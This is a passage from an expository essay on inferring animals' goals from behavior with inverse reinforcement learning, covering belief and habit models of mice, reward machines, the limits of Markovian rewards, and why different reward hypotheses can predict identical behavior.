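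Mice seem to make inferences like these in some tasks. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* compared two kinds of model for mice choosing between two options. One learned the value of each option directly, and the other inferred which of two hidden contexts the mouse was in. The inference models consistently described the mice's behavior best, and they reproduced how the last three choices and outcomes affected the chance of switching sides. This doesn't show that mice calculate probabilities, because *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* found that an artificial agent can perform such tasks optimally without computing beliefs explicitly. But beliefs would be useful to an animal with several needs, since it could use the same belief about its surroundings whether it wants food or water.

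Beliefs complicate IRL because a wrong belief can look like an unusual desire. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, developed a method that infers reward and beliefs together. It assumes that the animal chooses sensibly given its own model of the world, which may be mistaken. The unknowns, $\theta$, include the rewards and costs as the animal sees them, and the probabilities that it assumes. Wu and colleagues estimate them by expectation-maximization:

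1. Given the current guess at $\theta$, the observer infers which beliefs the animal probably held at each moment from its actions and from what it could sense.
2. The observer then adjusts $\theta$ to make those beliefs follow more plausibly from the observations, and the actions follow more plausibly from the beliefs.

The switching-reward models use the same algorithm with modes in place of beliefs. Beliefs must follow Bayes' rule given $\theta$, whereas the observer estimates the switching rule for modes from the behavior.

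Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in a box and disappears from it at random, and the box's color is an unreliable clue to whether food is inside. Opening a box reduces the animal's reward by 0.3, and each move between neighboring locations reduces it by 0.2. The animal can also rest in the middle for a reward of 0.2. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal assumes these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Wu and colleagues report that they recovered both the animal's mistaken assumptions and its rewards from its behavior.

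A simplified version of the task shows why the observer needs to estimate both. Suppose the animal ignores the colors and reopens the first box once it thinks food is at least 50 percent likely. It would wait five steps after emptying the box if it knew the true probabilities, but its mistaken ones lead it to reopen the box after four, when the true chance of food is 44 percent. An observer who assumed the animal knew the true probabilities would conclude that it is willing to open boxes at worse odds, perhaps because it minds opening them less than it really does.

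The method needs strong assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal knows how the task works and is wrong only about its parameter values, and that the observer sees the same cues as the animal. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) relaxes the second assumption by allowing for sensory noise that the observer can't access. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) applies inverse rational control to look for such internal models in neural activity as well as in behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a parallel line of work in cognitive science that models people's judgments about others as inferences about planners who may hold false beliefs.

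Ke and colleagues suggest that the labyrinth mice rely on longer histories because they don't know the whole maze. Beliefs could also help explain this. On a belief account, the mouse would use the recent places to work out where it is or what lies ahead, and its reward need not depend on them. Ke and colleagues don't test this account. They describe adding recent places to the state as a common way to handle partial observability, and note that their model, SWIRL, does not represent beliefs explicitly.

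Ke and colleagues justify treating the mice as optimal on the grounds that they learned efficient routes to the water within the first hour of seven. This is in some tension with the suggestion that mice use longer histories because they are still learning the maze. Ignorance of the maze should matter most at the beginning. What a mouse has learned about the layout also builds up over many visits, so four recent places can't contain it. A mouse in the dark could use those places to work out which of several similar junctions it has reached, or the observer could use them to tell which way it is heading. Fitting the first hour separately from the later ones would help test the suggestion, because the advantage of longer histories should shrink with time if it comes from learning the maze.

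### Habits

Needs and beliefs change what the best action is. A habit can change the action even when the best action stays the same. The simplest way to model this is to add a term for repetition to the soft-optimal policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s_t, a_{t-1}) \propto \exp\Big(Q(s_t,a)/\lambda + \kappa\, \mathbf{1}[a = a_{t-1}]\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a = a_{t-1}]$ is 1 if the action repeats the last one and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the habit. The reward and the long-run values $Q$ are the same as before. This is policy memory. For a habit that builds up over many choices, a researcher can replace the indicator with a running average of how often the agent has recently taken each action:

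$$c_{t+1}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,c_t(a) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = a]$$

A large $\alpha$ makes the habit follow the latest actions, and a small one makes it slow to form and slow to fade.

Habits can produce behavior that looks strongly goal-directed. A hypothetical corridor mouse gets no reward anywhere, so left and right are always worth the same. It turns around at the walls, and elsewhere a habit strength of 3.6 makes it keep going in the same direction 97 percent of the time. If an observer sorts its passes through the middle cell by which end it visited last, it goes toward the other end on about 95 percent of them, matching the proportions in the original table. A switching-reward model fitted to this record could return a water map and a home map, even though neither place rewards the mouse.

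The mistake comes from the assumption that links behavior to reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that every IRL method needs such an assumption, and that most current methods treat the agent as either optimal or soft-optimal in one of two senses. None of these models includes $\kappa$. If the mouse goes right 19 times as often as left, the soft-optimal rule implies that going right is worth $\lambda \log 19$, or about $2.9\lambda$, more than going left. The method then fits a reward that produces this difference, so the inferred reward wrongly includes the effect of the habit.

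*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports that perseveration, the tendency to repeat earlier choices, largely drove what mice did in a two-choice task. The mice turned a wheel left or right for a liquid reward. One direction was rewarded 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after the first block the better direction usually changed every 125 to 175 trials. With blocks this long, repeating is often sensible because the last choice was probably the better one, so habit and belief predict similar choices for much of the session. Their predictions differ most after a failure, which should make an animal that relies on inference less confident in its current side, whereas a pure habit grows stronger with every repetition, rewarded or not. Several experiments use differences of this kind to separate habits from goals.

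Researchers can also model memory without mentioning reward. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* infers small controllers from behavior, each with a few internal states that record something about the past. It applies them to 159 sequences of choices by mice in a task where the better of two ports occasionally changes. Such a controller describes how the animal uses its memory, but leaves open whether the animal uses it to pursue a reward.

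Stigler and Becker have a different explanation of habit, in which repetition itself serves a fixed goal. Making a decision takes time and information, so it often pays to repeat an old one. They give the example of a shopper who can search for the lowest price before every purchase or keep returning to the same seller. If a search costs $C$, the good costs $p$ and the seller's price rises by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

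$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

If a search costs 9 percent of the price and the seller's price rises 2 percent with each purchase, the shopper should search every third time. The habit of returning to the same seller without searching should weaken when searching becomes cheaper, whereas a habit that comes only from $\kappa$ need not.

### How much can change without a change in desire

Whether these three mechanisms are enough depends on what counts as a change in what someone wants. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the claim that people's choices maximize expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes. In a standard expected-utility calculation, the value of an option $a$ combines beliefs about its outcomes $w$ with a desire for each one:

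$$V(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Bradley compares three models of how preferences change. In the classical conditioning model, people receive new information, while their fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The Jeffrey conditioning model also lets their prior beliefs change. Only the generalized conditioning model lets fundamental desires change as well. In the formula, $V$ changes only through $P$ in the first two models, while $U$ can also change in the third.

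The first model fits a mouse that learns the port is empty. A mouse that has drunk its fill is harder to fit, because its preference has changed mainly through its body rather than through learning. To keep $U$ fixed, we have to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that a drink while thirsty and a drink while sated are different outcomes with different utilities. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes this distinction systematically.

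*A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) argues more generally that information can't explain preference changes driven by experience or by other psychological changes. It instead treats each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which affect the agent's preferences at a given time. For instance, a mouse might compare places by how much water they offer, then later by how safe they are. Its preferences change when the dimensions that matter to it change, even if it learns nothing new.

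### The objection that a hidden variable can fit anything

An observer who may add any variable to the state can reconcile a fixed reward with any evidence. Suppose a mouse turns left, right, right and left at the same junction. The observer can posit an internal condition that was present only on the two right turns, and a fixed reward that favors right when the condition is present. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, makes the same point about economics, where any sequence of choices fits stable preferences if the preferences are complex enough. If no measured factor changed at the right time, an economist can always assume that an unmeasured one did. Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as a prime example.

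Stigler and Becker had made the same complaint about explanations based on changing tastes, which they said offer "endless degrees of freedom," while prices and incomes are subject to the laws of demand. They conceded that their own thesis can't be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Both complaints seem right to me, since an unrestricted hidden stock explains as little as an unrestricted change of taste.

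The best reply is to restrict the hidden variable. The observer should either measure it or state in advance how it changes, then apply the same rule to all the data. The variables in this section differ in how well they meet this standard.

| Hidden variable | What determines its next value | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption capital | Past consumption and education | How much skill each experience adds |
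| Bodily need | Current need, intake and losses | The set point and the shape of the drive |
| Belief | Bayes' rule applied to new observations | The animal's model of the world and what it senses |
| Habit | Past actions | How strong the habit is and how fast it fades |

Of the four, the simplest habit is the most restricted, because the observer already has the record of past actions and needs to fit only one or two numbers. Consumption capital is the least restricted, but even a general rule has some testable consequences. For example, Stigler and Becker predict that a lasting change in the environment will alter young people's behavior more than old people's, because old people have more skills suited to the old environment and fewer years to benefit from new ones.

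*Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) shows how a restriction makes such a theory testable. In its model, a household's utility depends on what it consumes now and on how much of certain habit-forming goods it consumed in the previous period. This habit is part of the reward, unlike the repetition term above. The price of a habit-forming good must then equal the value of enjoying it today plus the value, positive or negative, of its effect on tomorrow. The test searches for values that satisfy this condition and are consistent with one unchanging utility function. If no such values exist, the data refute the model. The model can let habits last longer, but if they can last as long as the whole record, no data can refute it.

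Crawford applied the test to records of household purchases and found that adding habits made considerably more households consistent with the theory. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because some households' purchases were consistent with at least three different economic models. Crawford also warns that adding up purchases over long periods smooths them, which can look like habit even if the household has none.

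An experiment can change people's circumstances directly instead of inferring the change from their choices. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), named after Stigler and Becker's essay, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues used a randomized intervention that changed participants' opportunities, then examined whether it affected their risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence. The results for risk and competitiveness over time were consistent with stable preferences that depend on a person's circumstances. Confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

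The experiment also found that preferences differed considerably between people at any one time. Unless differences in circumstances explain this, it counts against the claim that tastes are much the same for everyone, but each person's tastes could still be stable. The result for confidence is harder to classify, because Stigler and Becker could treat past experience as another kind of capital and keep the underlying tastes fixed. This would only redescribe the result unless they specified which experiences build confidence and by how much, then predicted the confidence of people who had not yet had them.

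## The view that the reward itself depends on history

In Crawford's model of habit, what a household bought in the last period changes how much it enjoys the same goods now. Reward can also depend on the order of events. A guard who has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in that order gains nothing by entering C before B. A mouse might want one drink per visit to the water port, so a second drink is worth nothing until the mouse has gone home and come back. Promising to return a book gives a person a reason to return it that they would not otherwise have, and whether the past can matter morally in this way affects what an observer should conclude about the person's values.

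Thirst and beliefs also connect the past to present choices, but through the condition of the body or the agent's knowledge of its surroundings. Room C is the same whether or not the guard has been in B, and the guard may know the building perfectly. The guard wants to visit the rooms in sequence, so the reward for entering C has to depend on history.

### Reward machines

If a reward could be any function of history, it would be very hard to infer, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. In the corridor, 20 choices between left and right allow more than a million histories. Abel and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason for studying Markovian rewards. A reward machine avoids the problem by sorting histories into a few classes and ignoring the differences within each class.

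Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, define a reward machine by five parts:

- a finite set of nodes $U$;
- a starting node $u_I$;
- a finite set of events $E$;
- a rule $\delta_u(u,e)$ that gives the next node when event $e$ occurs in node $u$;
- a rule $\delta_r(u,e)$ that gives the reward for that event.

A labeling function $L(s)$ connects the machine to the environment by assigning an event to each state. For the corridor mouse, cell 1 produces the event "home," cell 5 produces "water," and the cells between them produce "blank." Two nodes are enough to describe a mouse that wants to alternate between the ends:

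| Current node | Event | Reward | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water next | Water | 1 | Home next |
| Water next | Home or blank | 0 | Water next |
| Home next | Home | 1 | Water next |
| Home next | Water or blank | 0 | Home next |

The reward for reaching cell 5 is 1 in one node and 0 in the other, so it is not a function of the cell. It is a function of the cell and the node together. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each node as a record of how far the agent has advanced toward its goal, and notes that the reward becomes Markovian on pairs of state and node. To use this fact, researchers build the product of the environment and the machine, an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,u)$:

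$$P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = p(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\big[u' = \delta_u(u, L(s'))\big], \qquad r\big((s,u),a,(s',u')\big) = \delta_r(u, L(s'))$$

The mouse moves through the corridor as before, and each new cell produces an event that updates the node. Five cells and two nodes make ten pairs, but only eight can occur because the node changes as soon as the mouse reaches the end it was heading for.

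Suppose the mouse is in the middle cell, the node is "water next," and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the mouse takes the best action at every later step, going right now is worth 2.62 and going left is worth 2.12. In the node "home next," the two values swap. A soft-optimal mouse prefers right in the first node and left in the second, and with a suitable reward size it goes in the preferred direction on exactly 95 percent of passes. This reproduces the original table, because the end the mouse visited last always determines the node.

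The nodes resemble the modes of a switching model, and the two accounts can sometimes predict the same behavior. But a node changes by a fixed rule when a recorded event occurs, while a mode changes with some probability at a moment the observer can't see. Unlike the agent in a switching model, an agent that plans over the product also takes future changes into account.

The history-dependent reward in Ke and colleagues' SWIRL model is also a reward machine, with a node for each possible list of earlier places. A machine with far fewer nodes can keep some information for longer. If the corridor mouse wanders among the three middle cells for ten steps, its last four locations no longer show which end it visited, but the smaller machine's node still does.

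### What Markovian rewards cannot express, and what added state repairs

One of Abel and colleagues' examples of a task that no Markovian reward can express has only two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state. Suppose a mouse visits rooms A and B in turn, each with a left and a right lever. The mouse should use different levers in the two rooms, but it doesn't matter which lever it uses where.

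With a Markovian reward, the value of a policy is the sum of a part $f$ that depends on the lever in room A and a part $g$ that depends on the lever in room B. Both acceptable policies must reach the highest possible value, $M$:

$$f(\text{left}) + g(\text{right}) = M, \qquad f(\text{right}) + g(\text{left}) = M$$

Adding the equations shows that the values of the two unacceptable policies, left in both rooms and right in both rooms, sum to $2M$. Neither can exceed $M$, so both must equal $M$. Any Markovian reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The problem disappears if the state includes the lever the mouse used last, because the reward can then be higher for using the other one.

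Abel and colleagues drew sets of 200 random tasks in small environments, many with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks could not be expressed by any Markovian reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markovian reward for a task or determines that none exists.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best one. They examine three kinds of goal, and adding state helps with each to a different extent.

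Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal amounts to maximizing a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$. This rules out giving one reward strict priority over another, or maximizing the smaller of two expected totals. Memory doesn't remove this limit, because their definition concerns expected totals. Suppose one policy brings a mouse one unit of food and no water, and another brings one unit of water and no food. The smaller total is 0 under either policy, but a coin flip between them gives an expected 0.5 of each, so the coin flip is better than both if the goal is to maximize the smaller expected total. Under any single reward, however much history it uses, the value of the coin flip is the average of the two policies' values, which can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate's illustration suggests that memory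 would help, because their agent's best choice depends on how much of each reward it has already collected. Memory would be enough if the mouse cared about the smaller of the amounts it actually collected, since the state could then include the running totals.

Attitudes to risk are easier to repair. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A common way to model this is to apply a concave function $f$, such as the square root, to the total reward. The sure option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But if the agent has already collected 100, the sure option gives 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so the agent should now gamble. Its choice therefore depends on its past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove that when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their total rewards can differ only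 by a scale factor and an added constant. No Markovian reward on the original states can therefore reproduce the square root.

Adding the running total $x_t = \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k r_k$ and the time $t$ to the state removes this obstacle. The new reward is the change in $f$, with the discount undone:

$$r'_t = \gamma^{-t}\big[f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_t)\big], \qquad \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r'_t = f(x_\infty) - f(0)$$

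An agent that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards maximizes the expected value of $f$. The running total can take infinitely many values, so a reward machine with finitely many nodes can usually only approximate these rewards. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception to their theorem. In a tree-shaped environment, a Markovian reward can apply any transformation to the total, because only one route leads to each state and the state therefore already determines the history.

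The remaining goals, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. In any one environment, an ordinary Markovian reward can express this goal by penalizing states from which the agent can't return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Adding a record of past events to the state doesn't help, because a mouse that walks through a door and keeps going leaves the same record whether or not the door has locked behind it. The added state would have to describe the environment's transition probabilities.

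| Goal | What the state must include |
|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | The current stage of the patrol |
| Use different levers in two rooms | The lever used last |
| Maximize a concave function of total reward | The running total and the time |
| Maximize the smaller of two expected totals | Nothing suffices |
| Always be able to return, in every environment | The environment's transition probabilities |

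Reward machines therefore cover one important part of what Markovian rewards miss, namely goals for which a finite summary of past events is enough.

### Inferring the machine from behavior

Earlier methods for learning reward machines usually needed to observe the rewards, which someone watching a mouse can't do. Shehab and colleagues infer the reward machine from the agent's policy alone, given the environment and the event labels. They assume that the agent is soft-optimal in the product of the environment and the true machine.

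1. Index the policy by event sequences. The observer can't see the nodes, so the policy takes the form $\pi(a \mid s, \sigma)$, the probability of each action in state $s$ after the sequence of events $\sigma$.
2. Find sequences that must lead to different nodes. The agent's choice depends only on its state and node. If $\pi(a \mid s,\sigma) \ne \pi(a \mid s,\sigma')$ for some action in the same state, the machine must reach different nodes after $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$.
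3. Search for the smallest machine. Starting with one node, a solver for logical constraints checks whether any machine keeps all these pairs apart. If none does, the observer adds a node and tries again.
4. Fit the rewards. With the nodes and transitions fixed, the observer applies ordinary IRL to the product, requiring the reward to depend only on the node and the event.

In the corridor, the mouse can reach the middle cell after "home, blank, blank" or after "water, blank, blank." It goes right 95 percent of the time in one case and 5 percent in the other, so the machine needs more than one node, and two are enough. Sequences followed by different choices must lead to different nodes, but those followed by the same choices may do so too.

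A longer record could always reveal a new difference, so the observer needs to know when to stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of nodes. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side. Their nodes and the agent's state can form at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Cutting the steps between the repeats leaves the final combination unchanged, so any mistake that a long sequence would expose also shows up in a shorter one. For the corridor mouse with $u_{\max} = 2$, the bound is $5 \times 2^2 = 20$ events.

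In practice, much shorter sequences can be enough. Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that patrolled four rooms in order, on a grid with 16 cells. The bound for four nodes is 256 events, but sequences of up to six events left only six possible machines, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. With a hallway added between the rooms, the robot needed more steps to reach each stage, and the method again recovered the machine, this time from sequences of up to nine events.

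These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, and the separation rule has no tolerance for error. Suppose a mouse goes right on 95 of 100 passes after one sequence and on 93 of 100 after another. The difference could easily be chance, but the rule, applied literally, would require two nodes. In the journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), Shehab and colleagues extend their results to demonstrations from an optimal policy and apply the method to a robotic arm and to data from real mice.

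Topper and colleagues take a Bayesian approach that allows for noise from the start. For each candidate machine, they compute how likely the demonstrated actions would be if the agent favored actions with higher long-run value in the product. They combine this likelihood with a prior that favors simple machines, in which most events bring no reward and leave the node unchanged. There are too many candidates to check them all, so they use simulated annealing, which starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes random changes to its transitions and rewards. The search sometimes accepts a worse machine, especially early on, which helps it avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

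They tested the method in three gridworlds. In each, they trained a learner on the best machine from three searches and compared its average reward with the expert's:

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bring coffee to an office | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Bring weak coffee (worth 1) or strong coffee (worth 2) | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

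The learner could outperform the expert because Topper and colleagues made the expert noisy, while the learner fully optimized the inferred reward. The learner's performance shows that the method can recover a useful goal from imperfect behavior. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the true machine, because different machines can lead to the same policy and the learner was tested in the gridworld that produced the demonstrations.

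The method also requires the number of nodes and the possible reward values in advance, whereas Shehab and colleagues' method requires only an upper bound on the number of nodes. Topper and colleagues did not run the closest earlier method for comparison. That method had handled 930 possible specifications, and they estimated that it would take weeks or months on their own problems, which have millions of candidates.

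### Who decides what counts as an event

Both methods rely on the observer to label the events, and poor labels can make the true goal impossible to represent. Suppose the observer of the corridor mouse gives home its own label but labels the water port "blank," like the cells between them. Suppose the observer also ignores repeated events, as Shehab and colleagues do in most of their examples to save computation. A mouse in the middle cell then has the same event history, "home, blank," whether it is going to the water or coming back. It acts differently in the two cases, so no reward machine over these events can fit its behavior.

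*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, published by the same team in 2026, removed the need for labels. The observer compares sequences of states instead of events, and the solver looks for a labeling and a machine that together explain the policy. On the patrol task, sequences of up to nine states left 36 solutions. These were the six ways of renaming the nodes combined with six ways of renaming the labels, so the method had correctly identified which cells belonged to the same room.

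Learning the labels greatly increases the amount of data. At a depth of nine, the patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of sequences that had to lead to different nodes. To reduce this number, Shehab and colleagues looked for pairs that split the remaining candidate machines roughly in half, then used the policy to check those pairs. About 97 percent of the 30 trials with the larger of two sample sizes narrowed the candidates to the true solution and its renamings by a depth of 13. These trials needed only about 292,000 separated pairs. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates.

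This version still assumes that the observer knows the policy. The observer can easily consult it in a simulation, but with a mouse they would have to wait for the chosen histories to occur, or guide the mouse through each one often enough to estimate what it does next. The observer still decides what to record as a state. If the mouse responds to a smell that the record leaves out, relabeling the cells won't recover that information.

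### Why the smallest machine may be wrong

An observer can always make a reward machine larger without changing the behavior it predicts, for instance by splitting one node into two identical ones. The observer therefore needs some preference for small machines. But the smallest machine that fits the behavior can leave out differences that matter to the agent.

Shehab and colleagues found an example in a task where a robot stacks blocks. The robot has to make arrangement $a$ and then arrangement $b$ without passing through arrangement $d$. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through $d$, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes, two of which stand for success and failure. In both, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random.

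With up to four nodes allowed and sequences of up to eight events, more than 1,000 sets of nodes and transitions fitted the behavior. With at most three nodes, the method found a single machine, apart from renamings. Three nodes can be enough because one node can stand for both endings if the rewards are adjusted to make up for it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 10 for finishing the stack has the same discounted value as a reward of 1 at every step from that moment on. An observer who chose the smaller machine could therefore conclude, without contradicting the robot's behavior, that the robot was rewarded only once, for finishing the stack, and that it was equally well off after success and after failure.

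Inferring a machine from behavior can also produce too many nodes. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 for eating a cookie in an environment it can only partly see. A very simple machine predicts this reward correctly but records nothing that would help the agent find the cookie. A successful agent has to remember where it has looked, so its choices depend on its history, and the separation rule would add nodes for this. Those nodes would describe what the agent knows about the cookie's location, even though it is rewarded only for eating the cookie.

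Shehab and colleagues acknowledge this distinction in their 2026 paper. They identify two main reasons an agent might need memory: it can't see everything relevant to its choice, or its task has stages. Their method is meant for tasks with stages and assumes the agent sees the full state. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses separate "transition machines" to represent dependence on history that doesn't come from the reward.

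The distinction matters for real mice because the labyrinth's water port has a delay between drops. An observer who records only the mouse's location could fit a reward machine in which a second visit is worth nothing until the mouse has been somewhere else. The machine might predict the mouse's movements well, but the history dependence would come from the port's delay. An observer who also recorded whether a drop was available could explain why the mouse leaves the port with a Markovian reward for water.

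## When different accounts predict exactly the same behavior

A mouse may leave the water port because a second visit is worth nothing to it, or because it knows that the next drop isn't ready. If both explanations give the same probabilities for all behavior that the available data could contain, they are observationally equivalent, and recording more moves won't help an observer choose between them.

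If nothing limits the number of modes, the length of memory or the form of the reward, an observer can rewrite any of the four accounts of the corridor mouse as any other. Most of this rewriting relies on two translations. The first turns a switching model into a single policy with memory, and the second describes any policy with memory as pursuing one fixed reward.

### From hidden modes to one policy with memory

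The record of a switching agent never includes its mode, so an observer who wants to predict the next action has to average over the modes. Let $h_t$ be the record so far, including the current state $s_t$, and let $b_t(z)$ be the probability of mode $z$ given that record. The chance of each action is then

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \sum_z b_t(z)\,\pi_z(a \mid s_t)$$

After seeing the action $a_t$, the observer revises the mode probabilities by Bayes' rule and allows for a switch:

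$$b_{t+1}(z') = \frac{\sum_z P(z' \mid z)\, b_t(z)\, \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_y b_t(y)\, \pi_y(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The environment's transition probabilities are the same in every mode, so they cancel. The product of the averaged action probabilities and the transition probabilities along a record exactly equals the record's probability under the switching model.

Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between left and right. It goes right with probability 0.9 in one mode and 0.1 in the other, it changes mode with probability 0.1 after each choice, and both modes are equally likely at the start. Its first choice is right with probability 0.5. If it goes right, the probability that it was in the mode that favors right rises to $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. The possible mode change before the next choice lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the mouse goes right again with probability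 $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$.

| Choices so far | Probability of the right-going mode | Chance of going right next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Right | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| Right, right | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| Right, left | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| Right, right, left | 0.461 | 0.469 |

At any moment, the switching mouse goes right with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its mode. The best prediction for an observer who can't see the mode is 0.756. But a second mouse with no modes could keep a graded memory of its own choices and go right with exactly the probabilities in the last column. The two mice's choices would have the same statistics no matter how long we observed them.

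PRISM, the recurrent model of Sheng and colleagues, comes close to this form because it weights the mode policies by probabilities computed from the record. Given the record, the modes at different steps are independent, so no switching rule makes a mode persist. Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes in the weights only for the mouse labyrinth, so the long water and home segments there depend on both the penalties and the behavior.

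### From any policy to one fixed reward

The second translation starts with any policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ that gives every action some chance after every history. Treat the whole history as the state, and use the same logarithmic reward that reproduced switching habits:

$$r(h,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

The policy is soft-optimal for this reward, and the proof takes three lines. Suppose that the value $V$ of continuing is zero after every history. Then:

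$$Q(h,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid h) + \gamma \cdot 0$$

$$V(h) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(h,a)/\lambda\big) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = \lambda \log 1 = 0$$

$$\frac{\exp\big(Q(h,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(h,a')/\lambda\big)} = \pi(a \mid h)$$

The second line confirms the assumption, and the third recovers the original policy. Any other policy would do worse, because wherever its action probabilities differed from $\pi$, the reward plus the bonus for randomizing would be negative on average.

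For the mouse with two modes, at $\lambda = 1$, this construction gives a reward of -0.69 for either first choice. After the mouse has gone right twice, the reward is -0.22 for going right again and -1.63 for going left. The reward function never changes, so a mouse that alternates between two goals behaves exactly like a mouse with one. The construction also works for habits, moods and random whims. Without restrictions on the reward or the state, the claim that an agent has one fixed reward is consistent with any behavior.

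The logarithm also helps to turn a reward machine into a switching model. Each node becomes a mode, and the mode changes whenever an event would have changed the node. A switching agent plans as if its current mode will last, so the machine's own rewards might make it behave differently. Giving mode $z$ the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s,z)$ avoids this problem. The two-node machine for the corridor mouse becomes a two-mode model, and no record of the mouse's moves can distinguish the model from the machine.

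The reverse is only approximately possible with a finite machine. In the left-right example, each additional move right raises the chance that the next move is also right, from 0.756 to 0.805 and on toward a limit of about 0.811. A finite machine has only one probability of moving right per node, so it can't match every value in this sequence, but adding nodes can bring it as close as desired.

It is tempting to dismiss the logarithmic reward as a trick that any preference for simple explanations would rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity doesn't help. They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. They measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Such a program needs only a little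 extra code to output the policy too, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several empty explanations are almost as simple as the policy:

- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative;
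- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect an explanation with sensible goals and realistic human biases to be longer than these. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length. In the reversed version, a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and reliably fails to get it. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one. Still, a researcher who prefers short explanations has no evident reason to expect the shortest one to be sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about rewards or planning that they can't get from behavior alone.

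### Many rewards for the same policy

Suppose an observer has settled on a state and assumes that the agent is soft-optimal. The policy still doesn't determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose any function $v$ over states and find exactly one reward that produces the policy with $v$ as its long-run value:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

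Setting $v = 0$ gives the logarithmic reward again. A corridor with five cells and two actions has ten unknown rewards. The two action probabilities in each cell sum to one, so the policy provides only five independent numbers and leaves five degrees of freedom in the rewards. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this freedom is essentially the only ambiguity when the environment and discount factor are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards for events that never happen are also undetermined.

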